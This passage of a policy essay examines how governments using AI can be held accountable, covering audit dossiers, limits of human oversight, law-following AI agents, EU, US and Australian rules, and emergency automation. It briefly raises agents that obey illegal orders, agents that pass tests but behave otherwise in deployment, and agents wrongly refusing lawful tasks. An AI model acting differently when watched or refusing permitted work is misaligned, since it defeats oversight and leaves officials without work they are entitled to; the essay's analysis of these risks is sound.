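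How much AI helps people challenge the government depends on whether officials have to act on their complaints. A chatbot can write an excellent appeal, and an independent judge may then order the government to pay. In a country where judges do what the president tells them, a better appeal won't change the result, but better facial recognition will still help the government find the person who wrote it. AI is therefore likely to widen the differences between countries, because it helps people use rights that are already enforced but also helps governments repress people who have none.

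Access to data matters as well. A newspaper and an intelligence agency might use the same model, but the agency can combine it with tax returns, phone records and border crossings. A court or legislature that can't see an agency's records can't check them, however good its software is.

People inside the AI companies can still object. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to have strong incentives to automate their own research, which would leave fewer employees who know enough to object.

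## Can a fast state be kept accountable?

Officials, suppliers and AI engineers may all fail to stop an abuse, so a government that automates its work needs checks that don't depend on someone refusing to take part. How much a check slows the government depends largely on when it happens. Three months of testing delays a system's launch but doesn't slow the decisions it makes afterwards. Having an official review every decision slows them all. Auditing past decisions doesn't delay them, but it comes too late for the people the system has already harmed.

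### Caputo's three reforms

American judges usually review the reasons an agency gives for its decision, but if a language model wrote those reasons, they may not be the real ones. Caputo wants judges to ask whether the agency tested the system properly, and proposes three changes to administrative law that would let them.

The first is a Model and System Dossier, a file that an agency must compile before it relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. The Dossier would state whether the system advises or decides, and how often officials overrule it. It would describe the training data, the error rates for different groups of people and the agency's attempts to make the system fail. It would also contain a monitoring plan, a log of every change, the names of the officials responsible and a note of anything the supplier keeps secret. A system that sorts incoming mail would need a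 much shorter Dossier than one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

The second sets extra requirements for "material" changes to a model. An agency can retrain a system so that it applies the same written rule differently, and nobody outside the agency would know. Under the proposal, the agency would have to announce an update and explain its likely effects if the update substantially changed the results, the factors behind them, the treatment of a particular group or the system's basic design. An update that in effect changed the legal standard would have to go through the ordinary process for amending a rule, including public comment. Minor updates would only need an entry in the log.

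The third is "deference to audit". If an agency had completed its Dossier, monitored the system and had independent auditors verify the work, a court would presume that the technical part of its decisions was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but not by arguing that AI in general is untrustworthy. Judges would be more sceptical of agencies that skipped the audits, which would give agencies a reason to complete them.

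### One disability claim

Suppose a warehouse worker with long COVID applies for disability benefits. The agency's system recommends refusal and an official agrees.

The worker's adviser reads the Dossier and learns that the agency trained the system on claims from before the pandemic. The system wrongly refuses 3% of eligible applicants overall, but the agency never tested it on people with long COVID. The adviser can cite these specific facts in an appeal.

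Meanwhile the agency retrains the system and runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims to see what has changed. The old version approves 4,000 and the new one 3,700, a fall of three percentage points. If the agency has set its threshold at two points, it has to give notice before it switches versions. Patients' groups can then ask whose claims account for the 300 fewer approvals.

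A new version can also change who gets approved without changing the overall approval rate. If it refused 300 more people with chronic fatigue and approved 300 more with back pain, the rate would stay at 40%, so Caputo is right to list effects on particular groups separately. An agency could avoid the threshold by making three updates that each lower the rate by one point. To prevent this, the agency should have to compare each version with the last one it announced, not with the previous month's.

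If the worker's case reaches a court, the judge first presumes that the audited system is sound. But the missing test is a specific flaw, so the judge can't rely on that presumption alone. The judge could send the claim back and order the agency to test the system on similar claims, without cancelling a million other decisions. Caputo generally prefers such remedies, but accepts that a court may have to set decisions aside if a system has systematically refused eligible people.

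The Dossier might take months to prepare, but it doesn't delay the worker's claim. The trigger is more of a problem because it delays good updates as well as bad ones. If the old version wrongly refuses 50 people a week, a six-week notice period means 300 more wrongful refusals. The agency should therefore be free to stop using a faulty system at once and send the affected claims to its staff, even if it has to wait before using the replacement.

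Going to court takes by far the longest. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) reports that in 2017 injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for the result of their disability appeals, and that about 7% were likely to die while waiting. The three reforms would probably do more for later applicants than for the worker who exposed the fault.

### Would the audits be theatre?

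Caputo summarizes Broughel's objection as a worry about "scrutability theater", in which agencies use AI to look open while working much as before. The Dossier could easily contribute to this. If a minister privately asked for fewer approvals, the Dossier would accurately record the stricter settings, and auditors would confirm them without learning about the request.

Caputo's main protection against this is to make agencies state the value judgements in their systems, such as how many eligible people they are willing to refuse. A minister would then have to defend the stricter setting in public, whatever the private reason for it. Caputo says the proposal works only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems, and that otherwise the Dossier will be one more layer of paperwork.

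Broughel wants reforms that hold agencies responsible for outcomes, and audits can be designed to do some of this. Having staff decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the system's answer, is much harder to stage than a good document, but it can miss faults that affect few people. If a group makes up a share s of all claimants, and the auditor checks n claims, then

chance that the sample includes anyone from the group = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

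A sample of 300 claimants has a 95% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 1% of all claimants, but only a 26% chance if the group makes up 0.1%. Even if the sample includes one such person, a single case can't establish a pattern. Auditors have to look for small groups deliberately, and complaints are often the best guide to which groups to check.

Auditors also need to be independent. An agency's own audit unit may share its blind spots, so Caputo would also involve inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within the executive branch, and the Government Accountability Office. Georgetown Law (2026) recommends a new Office of Government Integrity to detect and disclose misuse of the government's technical systems and data. But the president can dismiss executive branch officials, and dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. Audits that might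 embarrass the White House are safer with the Government Accountability Office because it works for Congress.

### Can a person check the machine?

Most proposals also rely on human oversight. Bullock and colleagues, for example, recommend hybrid institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight of AI. The policy scholar Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require.

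Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can get around this restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 rely on officials' discretion to overrule the system, but officials often overrule it at the wrong times. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

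Green also argues that these policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency adopts a system it would otherwise have rejected, reasoning that somebody will check it, and that person later takes the blame.

Some of this evidence is old. Green cites 2020 research in which London police thought live facial recognition matches were right three times as often as they were. The force's recent figures are far better, but they don't show that officers have become better at checking matches, because a more accurate system gives officers fewer mistakes to catch.

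Later research is somewhat more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result, or gave experts tasks unlike their own. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Some of the bias may therefore have arisen because participants had no reason to try hard. But a caseworker with 200 files to clear before evening may also have little reason to try hard, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

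Behaviour can also change over time, which a one-hour experiment can't detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

Better explanations may help reviewers, though it isn't clear how much. In a simulated parole exercise, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. It measured automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI, which is a rough measure because agreeing with good advice isn't a mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people making judgments with help from an AI that was usually but not always right, and concluded that it is hard to help them usefully.

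AI should be compared with real officials, who also make mistakes. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* reports that 44% of refusals of food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries, are incorrect. That rate is very high, even though official counts include procedural errors and not all of those families were eligible.

AI isn't ready to take over either. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a set of 459 questions about food stamps, the leading model answered about 77% correctly, which Vals AI considers too low for unsupervised use. People working with AI can do better than people alone. In a randomised trial reported in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, although use fell during a later pilot in Los Angeles.

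An agency can measure whether its reviewers catch errors. Caputo suggests tracking how quickly officials approve recommendations and how often they overrule them. That would expose someone who approves a case every three seconds, but an official who overruled 5% of cases at random would look diligent. A better test would be to plant known mistakes, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. If officials catch 20 of 50 wrong recommendations planted in the queue, the agency knows that they catch about 40%. Green would require agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and then to seek public approval.

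Agencies can also save time by reviewing only the decisions that would hurt people. If a system proposes approving 60 claims and refusing 40, the agency could pay the 60 at once and have officials study the 40. Some of the 60 claimants will be ineligible, but paying them by mistake does much less harm to the treasury than a wrongful refusal does to a family.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

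Audits and reviews are better at catching errors than at stopping a leader who deliberately gives an illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use only AI agents that refuse such orders. It calls the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that serve their boss and obey the law only to keep that boss out of trouble.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right, but the law that allows this covers only a "person". If an AI agent running the prison did the same thing and the state had immunity, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. Fear of prison, which an AI agent doesn't have, may also deter a guard from forging a note. O'Keefe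 and colleagues therefore want the law to bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless they have demonstrably been built to obey the law.

They don't think an agent should have to follow every law, because murder and violations of the constitution matter far more than jaywalking. They leave the exact list of laws for later research, but some cases are easy. American law makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the tax agency to audit a particular person, so an agent there should refuse.

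When the law is unclear, an agent could act on its own interpretation, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radical conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon.

This approach has trouble constraining the executive, where it matters most. Many legal limits on the executive never come before a court. The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent could refuse to follow one. A president who wanted to misuse the agents would probably first have a government lawyer write that the plan was legal.

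Giving judges the final word is also risky, because one judge could change the behaviour of every government agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of three randomly chosen judges.

Checking an order against clear law should take seconds, but mistaken refusals would cause more delay. If agents handle a million lawful tasks a day and wrongly refuse one in a thousand, officials must sort out 1,000 stoppages daily. O'Keefe and colleagues regard slower adoption as perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. They are optimistic that governments can design around this problem, but say the work remains to be done.

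Refusal also fails if no agent sees the whole order. One agent could compile a list of donors to the opposition, another could look up their tax records, and a third could schedule audits. Each step might look lawful by itself. An agent might also refuse illegal orders during tests but carry them out in actual use, which is a reason to keep testing after deployment.

Another objection is that refusal moves power from elected leaders to AI developers. A developer decides how its model learns to interpret the law, and one odd interpretation could affect every agency that uses the model. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how a developer's idea of harmlessness can interfere with an agent's loyalty to the person it works for. It concludes that agents should be loyal except when loyalty would mean breaking the law.

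O'Keefe and colleagues likewise think that the law is a more legitimate standard than a developer's values. They have a point, because voters can change a law but not a company's training methods. But the developer still has to turn the law into a model's behaviour. Governments could limit the developer's influence by publishing the list of laws the model must follow, having outsiders test the model and giving officials a quick way to appeal a refusal.

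Officials could also remain free to carry out an order themselves, and sign for it, if the AI refuses. The developer would then have no veto over lawful orders, and an illegal order would need a person willing to take responsibility for it. But in a government with hardly any staff left, the AI's refusal would come close to a veto.

The proposal would also mean giving legal duties to something that isn't a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an estate that nobody has yet inherited can owe tax. But the tax office can seize the estate's assets, while an AI agent has nothing to lose, so the duty works only if people enforce it on whoever builds or runs the agent.

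### What the law requires now

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act classes many government uses as high-risk, including systems that help decide who receives benefits or asylum. Public bodies will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to overrule it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not help them catch more errors.

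Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply. Bans on a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, which include some of the most dangerous uses of speed.

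It may also fit AI agents poorly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of human oversight assume a system that gives a person an output. An agent, however, may have taken 40 actions before anyone checks them.

Europeans have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Green warned that agencies could avoid this rule by having an official approve automated decisions without really reviewing them. The EU's top court narrowed that loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That reasoning could probably extend to an agency whose officials nearly always follow a score.

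The main US rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The office told agencies to adopt AI faster and gave them a year to introduce minimum safeguards for high-impact systems, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create greater risks or unacceptably impede critical operations.

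The memorandum doesn't let people sue when an agency ignores it, and a later administration can withdraw it. Caputo would build on its requirements by putting them into administrative law, so that courts could enforce them.

Australia's reforms respond to particular failures in Robodebt. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, and it must publish decisions that have significant implications for government policy, so officials can no longer lose case after case in private and carry on as before. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate.

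Disclosure helps journalists and lawyers more than it helps someone who has just received a false debt notice. The royal commission wanted more than disclosure, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. The government opened a consultation on the framework in November 2024.

### Acting first in an emergency

Some threats leave no time for any of these checks before the government acts. The law already deals with this by letting officials act at once and seek approval afterwards. Under the AI Act, police can start using live facial recognition without permission if the need is urgent and the situation is one of the few where it is allowed, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

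A government could apply the same idea to software. In the town with solvent in its river, it might work like this:

1. The council votes in advance that software may close the water intake if two separate sensors detect solvent above a stated level.
2. The software may take only steps that people can easily reverse. It can close the intake, but it can't empty the town's tanks.
3. It sends a record of every reading and command to an outside auditor as it acts, so the water company can't edit the evidence later.
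4. Its authority expires after an hour. An official on call then has to decide whether to keep the intake closed.
5. Within a week, somebody from outside the company reviews what happened and publishes the result.

This design costs months of preparation but almost no time when the solvent arrives.

The time limit helps make a step reversible. A bank can freeze an account for an hour and do little damage, but if it keeps the account frozen for a month, the owner may lose a home. Someone other than the person who benefits from the power should have to approve its renewal. American presidents can renew national emergencies by themselves, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

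The review should also look at false alarms, and the people they harmed should be compensated. If every mistaken closure costs the water company money, its managers have a reason to count the harm honestly when they propose a threshold.

Reviews can also have automatic consequences. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends "if-then" triggers that tighten controls when certain incidents occur. For example, after three false closures in a month, the software could lose its authority until the council votes again.

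The arrangement depends on emergencies being fairly rare. If the software acts 500 times a day and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 1,000 hours a day. Reviewers would have to check only a sample, and most mistakes would again go unnoticed unless somebody complained. The arrangement also can't help with a threat nobody foresaw, or with a government that appoints its own reviewers and ignores them.

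It suits some threats much better than others:

| Threat | What software could do at once | What people should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Suspend an account or isolate one part of the network | Whether to shut down a whole hospital's systems |
| Earthquake | Brake trains and stop lifts | When to resume service |
| Flood | Move crews into position and send small cash payments | Whether to flood farmland to save a town |
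| Epidemic | Send test kits and alert investigators | Whether to close schools or borders |
| Suspected benefit fraud | Ask the employer for records | Whether to stop payments |
| Missile attack on a ship | Fire at the incoming missile | Whether to strike the country that launched it |

Cash payments are hard to reverse, but a mistaken payment does little harm. Missile defences are a real exception to the rule about reversible steps. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Navies accept a similar risk because a crew that waits may die within a minute. No later review can undo the deaths of the crew, or of a pilot shot down by mistake. At the other extreme, an agency that suspects fraud has time to wait.
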